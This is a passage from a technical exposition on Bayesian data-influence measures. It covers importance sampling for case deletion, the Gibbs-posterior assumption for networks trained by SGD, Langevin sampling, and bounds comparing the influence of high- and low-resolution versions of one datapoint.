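One can estimate the effect of removing an observation without refitting by *importance sampling*, which reweights draws from the full posterior in proportion to exp(ℓ). Draws that fit the removed observation badly get the largest weights. If the posterior without the observation is a proper distribution, the weights have a finite mean, but their variance can be infinite. A few draws may then dominate the estimate, and the usual rule that its error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of draws no longer applies.

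Epifani, MacEachern and Peruggia (2008), in *Case-deletion importance sampling estimators*, worked out when this happens in linear regression with unknown noise variance. With k coefficients, n observations and the standard noninformative prior, the weights for removing one observation have a finite variance if

$$h < \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad n > k + 2, \qquad \frac{2e^2}{1-2h} < \mathrm{RSS}.$$

Here e is the observation's residual, and RSS is the sum of the squared residuals. At a leverage of 0.1, the squared residual can be up to 40% of the RSS, but at 0.4 the limit is 10%. If any one of the inequalities is strictly reversed, the variance is infinite. Epifani and colleagues also derive conditions for higher moments, with r in place of 2, and suggest using the number of finite moments as a measure of influence.

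The same requirement appears in the derivation of the variance ratio. Since p₁ is proportional to p₀ exp(−ℓ),

$$E_1\big[e^{2\ell}\big] = \frac{E_0\big[e^{\ell}\big]}{E_0\big[e^{-\ell}\big]}.$$

The left side is the second moment of the removal weights. When Frehr and colleagues add a datapoint, they assume that E₀[exp(ℓ)] is finite. This amounts to requiring that importance sampling could remove the point again with finite variance.

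For models without such formulas, people check the weights. *Pareto-smoothed importance sampling* fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy tails, to the largest weights and uses the fit to smooth them. The fitted shape parameter k̂ measures how heavy the tail is. As *BayesTime* (2020) summarises the theory, the raw weights have finite variance if the true shape k is below 0.5, infinite variance but a finite mean if it is between 0.5 and 1, and no finite mean if it is above 1. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015) reports good results for k̂ up to about 0.7. Above that, it recommends sampling directly from the posterior that excludes the observation, leaving out larger blocks of data in turn, or using a more robust model.

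A high k̂ often points to an influential observation, but k and influence are different quantities. In linear regression with known noise variance, the r-th moment of the weights is finite if h is below 1/r, which makes k equal to the leverage. The residual has no effect on k, although it can make the influence as large as one likes. (With a limited number of draws, a large residual can still raise the fitted k̂.)

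Montcho and Filippone (2026), in *Predictive-Context LOO*, make this distinction when they introduce a measure of deletion influence. They approximate leave-one-out predictions by giving synthetic data from a fitted Bayesian model to a pretrained prediction model. Because the synthetic data come from the full posterior, they needed a bound on the error from failing to remove the observation. Their measure is the variance of the likelihood under the posterior without the observation, divided by the squared mean:

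$$V = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_0\big[e^{-\ell}\big]}{E_0\big[e^{-\ell}\big]^2} = \chi^2(p_1\,\|\,p_0).$$

This equals the chi-squared divergence for a change of any size. If the loss varies little, V is close to Var₀[ℓ], and Montcho and Filippone prove that it falls as 1/N in regular models. For larger variations, taking the variance of the likelihood instead of its logarithm can make an enormous difference:

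| Loss under p₀ | Var₀[ℓ] | V | KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) | KL(p₁ ‖ p₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tail, even odds | 0.210 | 0.184 | 0.101 | 0.095 |
| a: 20 with probability 0.01, otherwise 0 | 3.96 | 0.010 | 0.190 | 0.010 |
| b: Gaussian with variance 1 | 1.00 | 1.72 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| c: 0 with probability 0.01, otherwise 5 | 0.25 | 35.1 | 0.856 | 2.093 |

A parameter setting that fits the datapoint terribly has a likelihood near zero, so making the fit even worse hardly changes V. Settings that fit unusually well can dominate V. V therefore ranks a, b and c in the same order as their KL-influences, whereas the loss variance reverses that order, although V greatly exaggerates the gaps. V is also finite whenever the likelihood is bounded above, so it avoids the infinite variance of the removal weights. Computing V for an observation already in the data requires draws from the posterior without it.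 For a new candidate, that posterior is the baseline, so the draws used for the loss variance also give V.

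## Which posterior a trained neural network has, and how to sample it

The formulas for KL-influence require draws of θ from the baseline posterior, but training a neural network usually produces one set of weights, and the training algorithm never computes a posterior. To apply the formulas to networks, Frehr and colleagues assume that the weights from repeated training runs follow a Gibbs posterior. The evidence for this assumption is mixed, and for many networks the Gibbs posterior does not exist without a prior.

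### The Gibbs assumption

Most networks learn by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the loss on a *minibatch*, a small random sample of the data. Because of this randomness, the final weights of each run are a draw from a distribution. The Gibbs assumption is that this distribution is proportional to exp(−total loss/γ).

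Frehr and colleagues take the assumption from two papers on privacy. In *White-box vs Black-box*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) studied membership inference, which means working out from a trained model whether an example was in its training data. They justify a distribution over weights by the randomness of training, but assume its Gibbs form without argument. In their account, a small γ describes averaged SGD. They then prove that the best possible attack needs only the model's loss on the example, so access to the weights doesn't improve it. If the attacker knows the rest of the training data, the attack uses the score log(p₁/p₀), whose average over models trained with the example is KL(p₁ ‖ p₀).

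In *Privacy for Free*, Dong, Zhao and Lyu (2022) use the assumption to argue that training on a small synthetic dataset condensed from the real one protects privacy. With m synthetic and n real examples, they derive a bound of order m/n on how much one real example can change the distribution of trained weights.

Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022), in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, called the assumption "unrealistic" and pointed out that it already implies *differential privacy*, a guarantee that no single example can change the probability of any outcome by more than a fixed factor. If the loss has range B, the density ratio p₁/p₀ = exp(−ℓ)/E₀[exp(−ℓ)] lies between e^(−B) and e^B, so anyone who actually sampled from a Gibbs posterior would get a privacy guarantee with or without condensed data. Carlini and colleagues consider Sablayrolles and colleagues' use of the assumption "harmless",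 because no privacy guarantee depends on it.

Frehr and colleagues don't offer a privacy guarantee either, but their interpretation of the loss variance depends on the assumption. One can compute the variance of a loss over any collection of networks, but the algebra connects half of that variance to the shift the datapoint causes only for a Gibbs posterior.

### Does SGD sample from a posterior?

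*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) analyses SGD with a constant learning rate (step size). The weights move towards an optimum and then bounce around it, settling into a stationary distribution that one can tune to approximate a posterior. The match depends on the minibatch noise. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) states that SGD would sample from a Gibbs posterior if this noise stayed the same throughout and were equally strong in every direction.

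Ordinary minibatch noise does not meet this condition. Near a minimum where the total loss has Hessian H, let η be the learning rate and C the covariance of the gradient noise. For small η, the covariance Σ of the weights satisfies

$$H\Sigma + \Sigma H = \eta\, C.$$

A Gibbs posterior has Σ = γH⁻¹, which requires C to be a multiple of the identity matrix. But in a regular model that describes the data correctly, C is roughly proportional to H, for the same reason that the WAIC penalty is close to the number of parameters. Σ is then a multiple of the identity, so the weights spread equally far in steep and flat directions.

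This can change the variance ratio a lot. Suppose the total loss has curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in another. Datapoints a and b have loss gradients of equal length, with a's along the first direction and b's along the second. The variance of b's loss is then 100 times that of a's under the Gibbs posterior, but the two variances are equal under the SGD distribution.

People usually lower the learning rate during training. Mlodozeniec and colleagues cite a standard theorem that, under some regularity conditions, SGD with suitably shrinking steps converges to points where the gradient of the total loss is zero. In a linear regression with a unique best fit, every run then ends at the same weights, so the loss variance between runs is zero, as it is for a Gibbs posterior with γ approaching zero. Neural networks have many such points, so the loss still varies between runs because they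 converge to different ones.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) give the best-known evidence for the Bayesian view in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. For each two-class task, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks until each one classified all the training examples correctly, and recorded the labels it gave to a test set. They compared each labelling's frequency with its Bayesian posterior probability, which they estimated from a *Gaussian process*, a model of very wide random networks. The two agreed closely for several architectures, datasets and variants of SGD, although batch size and the choice of optimiser made smaller differences.

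This agreement concerns functions, whereas the Gibbs assumption concerns weights. That difference alone would not matter for the loss variance, because the loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs. But the comparison uses only the labels, and networks that produce the same label can have very different losses. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 has a loss of 0.67, while one that gives it 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. The posterior in this comparison also treats all functions with zero training error as equally compatible with the data, instead of weighting them by exp(−total loss). The experiments therefore support a roughly Bayesian account of which classifications networks learn, but provide little evidence about the spread of their losses.

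In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) still treat it as a hypothesis that retraining with stochastic gradients approximates Bayesian inference. They rely on this hypothesis when they test posterior covariances against retrained networks, so their successful predictions are indirect evidence for it.

### Why the partition function is infinite for ReLU networks

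Frehr and colleagues use no prior and assume that Z is finite, but it is not finite for the network in their simulation, which has *ReLU* units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying all the weights into a hidden unit (including its bias) by a positive number a multiplies its output by a. Dividing the weights out of the unit by a cancels this change, so the network computes the same function for every a.

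Suppose d weights lead into the unit and k lead out. Write the incoming weights as a times a vector of length one, and the outgoing weights as s/a. The loss does not depend on a, so the integral over a separates from the rest:

$$Z = (\text{a positive factor}) \times \int_0^\infty a^{\,d-k-1}\,da = \infty.$$

The integral diverges at large a if d ≥ k and at small a if d ≤ k, so it is infinite for any network of this kind. More data cannot make it finite, because the symmetry holds for every input.

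A prior fixes the problem. Sablayrolles and colleagues assume either a uniform prior on a bounded set of weights or a prior already included in the loss, such as a penalty on large weights. The prior cancels in the derivation of KL-influence, but it still affects the result because it changes the distribution of θ.

Widening a uniform prior can change an observation's estimated influence by a factor of four. One example is the smallest ReLU network, with output v·max(0, wx), and five observations that all have input 1 and label 1. The loss is squared error at γ = 1, and the prior is uniform with both weights between −R and R. If w is negative, the output is zero for these inputs. Weights with negative w hold about 27% of the posterior at R = 10 and 95% at R = 100. As R increases from 10 to 100, the loss variance of a sixth identical observation falls from about 0.17 to 0.04.

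### Training many networks

One way to get draws is to train an *ensemble* of networks independently on the same data and compute the new datapoint's loss under each. The draws are independent, reflect the differences between separate solutions, and come from the distribution that training actually produces, whatever its form. Each draw requires a full training run, so large ensembles are practical mainly for small networks. Frehr and colleagues trained 10,000 networks for their simulation.

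The exact formula and the variance ratio were both computed from the same networks, so the reported errors of less than 3% come from truncating the cumulant series. They would look the same even if the networks did not follow a Gibbs posterior.

Testing the assumption itself requires training with and without the datapoint. Under a Gibbs posterior, adding the point should lower its mean loss by about Var₀[ℓ]/γ. Dividing the variance by the observed drop therefore gives an estimate of γ, which should be the same for every datapoint. The SGD distribution would fail this test on datapoints a and b, whose gradients lie along the steep and flat directions respectively. Their loss variances are equal, but adding b lowers b's loss 100 times as much as adding a lowers a's, so the two estimates of γ differ by a factor of 100.

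The test needs many runs. If the loss has variance σ² and γ = 1, the expected drop is σ², and the difference between the mean losses of two ensembles of S networks has a standard error of about σ√(2/S). For the drop to be twice the standard error, S must be about 8/σ², or 800 networks per ensemble for a variance of 0.01 and 80,000 for a variance of 0.0001. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note more generally that removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution of trained models so little that it takes many runs to see the change.

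### Sampling near one trained network

The alternative is to start from one trained network with weights θ* and sample around it. Kreer and colleagues use a *localised posterior*,

$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\Big(-\beta\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta, x_i) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2\Big),$$

where β = 1/γ is the inverse temperature and λ is the *localisation strength*. The second term is a Gaussian prior centred on θ*. Since the losses are never negative, it also guarantees a finite Z.

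To draw from this distribution they use *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD), which adds random noise to gradient descent. With a minibatch B_t of m examples, step size ε, and a vector ξ_t of independent standard Gaussian numbers, each update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big(\frac{n\beta}{m}\sum_{k\in B_t}\nabla\ell(\theta_t,x_k) + \lambda(\theta_t-\theta^*)\Big) + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\xi_t.$$

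The gradient pulls the weights towards low loss, the λ term pulls them back towards θ*, and the noise keeps them moving. At each step, the variance of the added noise is proportional to ε and that of the minibatch noise to ε², so the added noise outweighs the minibatch noise as ε shrinks. The sampler records the losses of interest after each update. Running several separate chains makes it less likely that one unusual path determines the result.

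The step size involves a compromise. Take a direction in which the negative log density has curvature h, so that the correct variance is 1/h. Ignoring minibatch noise, the chain's variance settles at

$$\frac{1}{h\,(1-\varepsilon h/4)},$$

which is 33% too high at εh = 1 and infinite at εh = 4. Successive positions have a correlation of 1 − εh/2, so a small step leaves consecutive draws almost identical. The steepest direction limits how large ε can be, and the flattest determines how long the chain must run.

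Kreer and colleagues tune nβ as a single number, on the grounds that the effective size of the dataset in ordinary training need not equal n. Their settings vary a great deal:

| Experiment | nβ | λ | ε | Chains × draws per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, ImageNet photographs | 10 | 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 15 × 1,000 |
| Language model, the Pile text collection | 2,000 | 7,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 1,000 |
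| Image-classifier retraining test, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 10,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 100 |
| Language-model retraining test, Wikitext | 800 | 50,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 300 |

An nβ of 10 gives all of ImageNet the weight of ten images. The choice of nβ and localisation strength λ affects which datapoints look influential. If the posterior is nearly Gaussian and β = 1, the loss variance is about gᵀ(H + λI)⁻¹g, where g is the datapoint's gradient at θ*. In the example with curvatures of 100 and 1, b has 100 times the variance of a without localisation (λ = 0), about 50 times at λ = 1, and about twice at λ = 100. With very strong localisation, the variance is roughly proportional to the squared length of the gradient.

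Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a rigorous way to choose β and λ, even though both help define the posterior. They found that their retraining results for images were stable across a wide range of settings, which is reassuring for their purpose. But a stable prediction score does not show that the variance ratios were stable too.

A localised posterior also leaves out disagreement between separately trained networks. If all the nearby weights give a datapoint the same loss, its local variance is zero, even if another training run would have given a very different loss. Running chains around several trained networks captures both sources of variance, because the total variance is the average variance within chains plus the variance of the chains' mean losses. Another limitation is that the posterior's centre θ* stays fixed when a datapoint is added, whereas retraining would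 usually move it.

### When the sampler fails

Convergence guarantees for SGLD usually require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance from the optimum, as Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local*. If it grows faster, large steps can overshoot. For the one-dimensional loss θ⁴ with β = 1 and no localisation, the update without noise takes θ to θ(1 − 2εθ²). Once |θ| exceeds 1/√ε, each step lands further from zero than the last and the chain diverges.

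The same problem affects *deep linear networks*, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in turn. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that with N layers and squared error, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights. Its gradient therefore grows faster than linearly with two or more layers.

Deep linear networks are still useful for testing samplers because their exact local learning coefficients are known. The local learning coefficient, a local version of the real log canonical threshold, describes how fast the volume of nearby weights with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε approaches zero. To estimate it, one subtracts the training loss at θ* from the mean training loss over the draws and multiplies the difference by nβ. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared estimates from five samplers with the true values, on networks of up to about 100 million parameters.

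Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where it was accurate. Two adaptive versions, which scale the step for each weight by the recent size of its gradients, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked pairs of networks correctly. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the version based on the optimiser RMSProp, partly because it fails obviously when the step size is too large, with huge estimates and spikes in the loss. On a small language model, plain SGLD could give plausible but inaccurate values without any sign of failure.

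No sampler was best everywhere. Plain SGLD's estimates were consistently too low at the most degenerate minima but accurate at more typical ones, where both adaptive versions gave estimates that were too high. The benchmark tests the mean of the total loss, and a sampler could get that right while misestimating the variance of one datapoint's loss. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the success of local sampling as an open theoretical problem because existing theorems do not explain it.

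### How many draws a variance needs

Even a perfect sampler gives a finite number of draws. For S independent draws, the relative standard error of the estimated variance is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2+\kappa_4/\kappa_2^2}{S}}.$$

If the loss is Gaussian, κ₄ is zero and the error is √(2/S), which is 14% with 100 draws and 1.4% with 10,000. Heavier tails increase the error. For squared-error loss with a Gaussian prediction and a label equal to the mean prediction, the error is 37% with 100 draws. For a loss that is 20 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0, the error is 98% with 100 draws and 10% with 10,000.

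The ratio of two datapoints' loss variances can be estimated more accurately than either variance if both estimates use the same draws. For Gaussian losses with correlation ρ and S draws, the ratio's relative error is about 2√((1 − ρ²)/S). With 100 draws, this is 20% for uncorrelated losses and 9% at a correlation of 0.9. Using separate draws for each datapoint would lose this advantage.

Langevin draws are not independent, so estimating a variance takes more of them than it would with independent draws. With the ImageNet settings in the table, successive positions under plain SGLD would have a correlation of about 0.95 in the flattest directions. If a loss has that correlation between successive draws, and the correlation decays geometrically as draws get further apart, 1,000 draws estimate its variance only about as precisely as 51 independent ones.

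### Choosing between the exact formula and the variance

For a datapoint not yet in the dataset, the exact formula uses only the losses already computed for the variance, so approximating saves no meaningful time.

Sampling error can be a reason. For a Gaussian loss with variance σ², half the variance is exact, and the relative error of its estimate does not depend on σ. The estimate from the exact formula has a relative error of about

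$$\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\sqrt{\frac{e^{\sigma^2}-1-\sigma^2}{S}}.$$

With 10,000 draws, this is 1.4% at σ² = 0.1, the same as for the variance, but 3.5% at σ² = 4. At σ² = 100 the exact formula is useless in practice. The true influence is 50, but the estimate is typically about 30, because the average of exp(−ℓ) depends on parameter settings so rare that 10,000 draws miss them. A language model's total loss on a long document could vary this much. In that case, the variance is the better choice only if the loss is close to Gaussian.

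The temperature γ gives a stronger reason to use the ratio of two variances instead of the exact formula. The exact formula uses ℓ/γ, but nobody knows γ for an ensemble of trained networks, and the networks may not correspond to any single γ, so setting γ = 1 is a guess. Once the networks have been sampled, the ratio can be computed without knowing γ, although it still assumes that they follow a Gibbs posterior at some temperature.

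With Langevin sampling, the user chooses β and so can apply the exact formula, but at the small values of β in the table, the result often differs little from half the variance of βℓ. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, nβ = 200 gives β = 0.004. If a datapoint's loss varies by at most 5 across the posterior, βℓ varies by at most 0.02, and half its variance is within 1% of the exact influence.

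## Comparing a high-resolution and a low-resolution version of one datapoint

A model can receive an image or recording at full resolution, x_h, or as a coarser version, x_l, with the same label. Frehr and colleagues derived the variance ratio to compare the two versions. If KL_h/KL_l is above one, the full-resolution version would shift the baseline posterior further than the coarse one. They then worked out how this ratio depends on the detail that downsampling removes.

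### Splitting the loss variance

Write x_h = x_l + x_r, where the *residual* x_r is the missing detail. The sum makes sense only if x_l has as many entries as x_h, so x_l is more like a blurred image of the original size than a smaller image. Frehr and colleagues approximate the loss on the full version by a straight line starting from the coarse one:

$$\ell(\theta, x_h) \approx \ell(\theta, x_l) + g(\theta)^{\top}x_r, \qquad g(\theta) = \nabla_x\,\ell(\theta, x)\big|_{x = x_l}.$$

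Unlike the gradients in earlier sections, g is taken with respect to the input, such as the pixels of an image. It still varies with θ, because different networks respond differently to the same pixel. Let σ_l² be the loss variance of the coarse version and Σ the covariance matrix of g, both under the baseline posterior. The variance of the sum is then

$$\mathrm{Var}_0[\ell(\theta, x_h)] \approx \sigma_l^2 + \|x_r\|_\Sigma^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_0\big[\ell(\theta, x_l),\, g^{\top}x_r\big], \qquad \|x_r\|_\Sigma^2 = x_r^{\top}\Sigma\,x_r.$$

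The middle term is the variance of gᵀx_r, which depends both on how much detail is missing and on how much the effect of that detail varies across plausible parameter settings. If the detail changes the loss by the same amount under every plausible setting, then gᵀx_r is constant, and both the middle term and the covariance are zero. The two versions then have the same influence, even if they look very different.

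### Bounds on the ratio and the difference

The covariance is hard to interpret, but it can't be larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations. Putting in its largest and smallest possible values and dividing by σ_l² gives

$$\left(1 - \frac{\|x_r\|_\Sigma}{\sigma_l}\right)^2 \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}_h}{\mathrm{KL}_l} \;\le\; \left(1 + \frac{\|x_r\|_\Sigma}{\sigma_l}\right)^2.$$

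If the covariance is not negative, dropping it gives a tighter lower bound, 1 + ‖x_r‖²_Σ/σ_l². This is never below one, so the full version is then at least as influential as the coarse one. Writing q for ‖x_r‖_Σ/σ_l, the bounds are:

| q | Lower bound | Lower bound if the covariance is not negative | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.01 | 1.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
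| 2 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 16 |

Without the assumption about the covariance, the bounds show which version is more influential only if q is above 2, because for smaller q the interval contains one.

These bounds apply to the linearised variance ratio, so the real KL ratio can fall outside them if the truncated cumulant series or the linear approximation is poor. Frehr and colleagues also tried adding the second derivative of the loss with respect to the input, but this did not improve the bounds in their simulations. The extra term introduces two more covariances, and they had to assume the worst case for each.

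Someone who has x_h can compute its loss variance directly from the same draws of θ that give σ_l², so the bounds save no computation in that case. They may be more useful when only x_l is available. The matrix Σ depends on x_l and the draws but not on x_r, and ‖x_r‖²_Σ is at most the largest eigenvalue of Σ times the squared length of x_r. A rough estimate of how much signal a device discards is therefore enough for an upper bound on the ratio.

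For the difference between the two influences, let p_l be the posterior after adding x_l, and let Δ = ℓ(θ, x_h) − ℓ(θ, x_l). Going from p_l to the posterior with x_h instead means adding a datapoint whose loss is Δ, which leads to the exact formula

$$\mathrm{KL}_h - \mathrm{KL}_l = \log E_l\big[e^{-\Delta}\big] + E_0[\Delta].$$

Truncating the logarithm after the second cumulant leaves half the variance of Δ under p_l, plus the gap between its baseline mean and its mean under p_l. Frehr and colleagues rewrite that gap as a covariance:

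$$\mathrm{KL}_h - \mathrm{KL}_l \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}_l[\Delta] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_l\big[\Delta,\, e^{\ell(\theta, x_l)}\big]}{E_l\big[e^{\ell(\theta, x_l)}\big]}.$$

Linearising Δ as gᵀx_r and bounding the covariance as before gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x_r\|_\Sigma^2 - \zeta\|x_r\|_\Sigma \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}_h - \mathrm{KL}_l \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|x_r\|_\Sigma^2 + \zeta\|x_r\|_\Sigma,$$

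where Σ is now the covariance of g under p_l, and ζ is the standard deviation of exp(ℓ(θ, x_l)) under p_l divided by its mean. Again there is a tighter lower bound, ½‖x_r‖²_Σ, if the covariance is not negative.

The square of ζ is the chi-squared divergence χ²(p₀ ‖ p_l), so ζ measures how far the coarse version shifts the posterior. When the loss varies little, ζ is close to σ_l. But in linear regression, ζ is infinite once the variance of the prediction at x_l reaches ½, so the bounds on the difference are useless from that point on.

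### When the full version has less influence

Frehr and colleagues use a two-class toy dataset to illustrate the intuition that more detail always means more influence. They had found that CIFAR-10 images, which are small colour photographs in ten classes, cluster more closely after downsampling, so they gave the low-resolution points one eighth of the variance of the high-resolution ones. Points far from the low-resolution cluster changed the fitted classifier most, and these were mostly high-resolution.

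However, the missing detail can also be what lets the model predict the label correctly. Take linear regression with squared error, and let s² be the variance of the prediction for x_l and r the gap between the label and the mean prediction. The prediction for x_h is the prediction for x_l plus a contribution from x_r. If that contribution has mean m, and c is its covariance with the prediction for x_l, then the formula that Frehr and colleagues derive becomes

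$$\mathrm{Cov}_0\big[\ell(\theta, x_l),\, g^{\top}x_r\big] = 4\big[c\,(s^2 + r^2) - s^2\,r\,m\big].$$

The covariance can be negative for two reasons. If m has the same sign as r, the detail moves the mean prediction towards the label. If c is negative, errors in the two parts of the prediction tend to offset each other, which can make the full prediction less uncertain than the coarse one.

Suppose that s² = 0.1 and r = 1, so that the coarse version has a KL-influence of 0.176. The detail could change this in several ways:

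| Effect of the missing detail | Prediction variance for x_h | Gap to the label | KL_h (exact) | KL_h/KL_l (exact) | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the mean prediction halfway to the label | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.051 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Halves each error in the prediction | 0.025 | 1 | 0.048 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Adds independent uncertainty | 0.15 | 1 | 0.250 | 1.42 | 1.54 |

In the first row, the full version has less than a third of the influence of the coarse one, because the model already predicts its label fairly well. With q at 0.49, the bounds that make no assumption about the covariance are 0.26 and 2.21, and the ratio of 0.29 lies just inside them. The tighter lower bound would be 1.24, more than four times the actual ratio, so it fails in this case.

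A helpful correction does not always make the covariance negative. If s² = 0.1, c = 0.05 and m = 0.4, the covariance is negative only for gaps between about 0.16 and 0.64. Smaller gaps leave little error to correct. At larger gaps, the term in c dominates because it grows as r², while the benefit of the correction grows only as r.

Frehr and colleagues counted how often the covariance was negative in a simulated regression as they removed more of each signal's energy (the sum of its squared values). The condition for the tighter bound failed for fewer than 20% of datapoints until they had removed about 58% of the energy, and for about 35% at the highest levels of removal.

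The coarse version has more influence than the full version only when the covariance is negative enough to outweigh the variance that the residual adds, which means below −½‖x_r‖²_Σ, so these percentages are not the share of points for which this happens. A slightly negative covariance puts the ratio below the tighter bound, but the ratio can still be above one. Even so, the tighter bound would have overestimated the minimum influence of the full version for up to a third of the points in this simulation.

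### The network simulation

To test the formulas on neural networks, Frehr and colleagues took the first 100 images from each of two CIFAR-10 classes. They needed coarse versions that satisfy x_h = x_l + x_r exactly, so they used a *wavelet transform*, which splits an image into bands of progressively finer detail that add up to the original. They split each image into a coarse base and three finer bands, then removed up to all three bands, starting with the finest. They then reduced each image to ten numbers by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the images vary most. Both steps are linear, so the equation still holds after the reduction.

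A network of four linear layers with ReLU units learned to tell the two classes apart. The researchers trained 10,000 such networks and repeated the whole simulation with five random seeds. Using the networks as draws from the baseline posterior, they found:

| Bands removed | KL_h/KL_l | Bounds on the ratio | KL_h − KL_l | Bounds on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.98 to 1.02 | 0.00018 | −0.00027 to 0.00027 |
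| 2 | 1.04 | 0.96 to 1.05 | 0.00060 | −0.00076 to 0.00078 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 0.00184 | −0.00309 to 0.00340 |

The full version was more influential at every level, and the ratios varied by less than 0.001 between seeds. But every pair of bounds is also consistent with the coarse version being more influential. With three bands removed, the tighter lower bounds are 1.01 for the ratio and 0.00016 for the difference. Both are in the right direction but far below the actual values.

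The upper bound of 1.21 implies that q is about 0.1, so the residual's own variance raises the ratio by only about 0.01. The remaining 0.12 or so, which is most of the extra influence, must come from the covariance term that the tighter bound leaves out. This covariance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between the loss on the coarse version and the change in loss when the detail is added. Networks that did badly on the coarse image thus tended to do even worse, relative to the others, on the full one.

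In a separate experiment, Frehr and colleagues measured how accurate the variance ratio was. They removed all three bands, kept between 2 and 100 principal components, and trained networks with two, three and four hidden layers. The variance ratio was within 3% of the exact KL ratio even for the smallest networks, and the error fell as the networks grew. The bounds also became tighter in larger networks, and looser as they removed more detail.

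### How demanding the test was

An error below 3% is less impressive when the ratio is so close to one. Guessing that the two versions had equal influence, without using the networks, would have given errors of 1%, 4% and 12% in the main simulation. The variance ratio clearly improves on that guess when three bands are missing, but with one band missing there is hardly any difference to predict.

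The PCA step probably contributes to this. The leading principal components of small photographs are mostly broad patches of light and dark, so removing the finest wavelet bands changes the ten numbers that the network receives much less than it changes the image.

The shifts were also small. The full version's KL-influence exceeds the coarse version's by 0.00184, or about 13%, which puts the two influences at about 0.016 and 0.014. The loss then has a variance of about 0.03 and a standard deviation of about 0.17, so even if its skewness were one, the third cumulant would change the estimated influence by only about 6%. Most of that error cancels in the ratio because the two versions have nearly the same loss distribution.

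The simulation tested the truncation in a case where one would expect it to work. It provides little evidence about how well the truncation works for comparing two unrelated datapoints, one of which may be an outlier, or for datapoints that shift the posterior a lot. In linear regression, the variance ratio overstated the difference between an ordinary and an unusual input by a factor of 2.6.

Frehr and colleagues also did not test whether the networks follow a Gibbs posterior, because they did not compare their KL divergences with networks trained on x_h or x_l.

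That comparison would have been feasible. With a loss variance of 0.03 and γ = 1, training about 270 networks with the datapoint and 270 without it would make the expected drop in its mean loss twice the standard error. With 10,000 of each, the standard error would be about 8% of the drop, small enough to usefully check the Gibbs assumption and γ. Confirming the ratio of 1.13 would be harder because the expected drops for the two versions differ by only about 0.004. Distinguishing them would take more than 15,000 networks per group.

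Mlodozeniec and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind for a different prediction method, *unrolled differentiation*. It follows a training run step by step and calculates how the final weights would change if an example counted for less. They applied it to networks trained on a dataset about concrete, predicted the distribution of outputs after removing a fixed subset of the data, and retrained without that subset. The retrained networks' outputs were closer to the predicted distribution than to the original one, in both mean and Wasserstein distance. Removing a whole subset makes the shift easier to detect than removing one example.

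Retraining for single examples is also possible if the model is small. Kaiser and colleagues left out each example in turn and retrained only a small classifier on top of a frozen, pretrained network, which made the calculation at least a thousand times faster. They report that the resulting ranking of examples carries over well to larger models. Training the same kind of classifier with x_h and with x_l could test the ratio for many datapoints, although the result would apply to the classifier rather than the full network.

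### Accuracy is a separate question

Frehr and colleagues also trained larger image models, a vision transformer and a convolutional network, on mixtures of high- and low-resolution data and measured their accuracy on high-resolution test data. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and recordings of spoken digits, adding low-resolution data consistently improved accuracy when high-resolution data was scarce, and the gains shrank as the share of high-resolution data grew. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images at full resolution, models trained on those images alone could not match the best mixed training with any amount of weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights), so the low-resolution images did more than regularise the model.

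Another experiment used Fed-ISIC-2019, a collection of skin-lesion images from several institutions. One institution trained on 10% of its own images at full resolution and received all the other institutions' images at low resolution. Balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy over the classes, rose from 0.339 to 0.566 for the transformer and from 0.326 to 0.484 for the convolutional network. Most of this gain remained when noise or blur was added to the other institutions' images before downsampling.

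These results are good evidence that low-resolution data can be useful, but they don't test the theory of KL-influence, because they involve thousands of datapoints added together, while the theory compares two versions of one datapoint. More importantly, the formula for KL-influence contains no test data, so it doesn't show whether a shift makes predictions better or worse. Harutyunyan and colleagues show that the KL divergence between weights trained with and without an example is an upper limit on the unique information that the example gives about the weights. A mislabelled example can give a lot of this information, and Kaiser and colleagues use their version of the divergence to find such examples.

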